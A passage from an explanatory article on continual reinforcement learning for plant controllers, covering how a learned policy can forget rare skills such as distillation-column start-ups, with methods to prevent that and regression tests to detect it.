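where KL is the same divergence that TRPO limits. With this term, the robot arm completed all four stages 80% of the time. The method needs no rewards, only the stored states and the old policy's actions in them. If the old policy was poor at start-ups, engineers could store the actions of a better controller instead.

It is crucial to choose the right states in which to match the old policy. A variant called kickstarting trains the new policy to match the old one in the states the new policy currently visits. It gave the best NetHack score, but it did not preserve the box-pushing skill well, because the policy did not reach those puzzles early in training. On the column, kickstarting would keep the policy from adapting in steady operation, where it needs to adapt, and would not protect its ability to handle start-ups.

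Using separate policies avoids the conflict between modes. *HOFLON* points out that start-ups and product changes have a clear beginning and end and need different control strategies from steady operation. Its method learns only from records of those transitions. In two simulated case studies, it did better on average than the best transition in the records.

*Continual Reinforcement Learning for HVAC Systems Control* (Bekal, Ghareeb and Pujari, 2025) used a simulated heat pump to test a network that generated separate building-model weights for each task. A penalty discouraged changes to the weights for earlier tasks. After training on a second task, the system needed only five episodes of practice to perform well on the first again. The method protected the building model, but each task still required training a new policy.

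Switching between policies works best when the mode is obvious. A column can start up under its existing procedure and switch to the learned policy once the temperature is steady, so the policy never has to handle start-up. Cold weather and feed changes have no clear boundary, so replay suits them better.

Pausing learning when the data are uninformative, which also helps against bursting in adaptive controllers, only partly protects against forgetting. Fouling can make steady data very informative about steady operation, so learning continues even though the data contain nothing about start-ups.

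### Testing for lost responses

Forgetting how to start up the plant barely changes a controller's average performance. Suppose forgetting adds 50 units to the cost of each start-up. With two start-ups a year, that averages 0.27 units a day, compared with a day-to-day standard deviation of 5. The extra cost would probably set off an alarm on the day of a start-up, but the damage would already have happened. Returning to last month's policy might not help either, since the controller may have lost the skill several months earlier.

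Comparing the old and new policies on alternate days has the same weakness. If start-ups occur at random twice a year, a 154-day comparison has a 43% chance of including none. If it includes a single start-up, only one of the policies has to handle it.

Engineers therefore need to create the rare conditions in a test. Software developers do regression testing, rerunning old test cases after each change to catch anything that has stopped working. Before each release, the column's engineers could similarly simulate cold start-ups, abrupt feed changes, pump failures and severe cold. Each type of event should have its own pass marks for the smallest constraint margin and the recovery time. Engineers should again compare each candidate with the last version that people approved, because small losses can add up.

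The number of simulated runs also matters. If 20 random variations of a start-up all succeed, the true failure rate could still be as high as 14% at 95% confidence. If 300 all succeed, the upper limit is about 1%. These limits apply only to the simulator, which may be least accurate in conditions the plant rarely experiences.

Without a good simulator, engineers can still add recorded start-up states to the nightly comparison of the new and approved policies' actions. They can also measure the value network's error on the same records. For the one-weight policy, the comparison would immediately show the 5-point change in steam at 37 °C.

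Engineers must keep some records of rare conditions out of training, or the network could pass the test by memorising them. With ten recorded start-ups, they might train on seven and test on three. They can also run the learned policy in shadow mode whenever the existing controller starts up the column, which would add two test cases a year.
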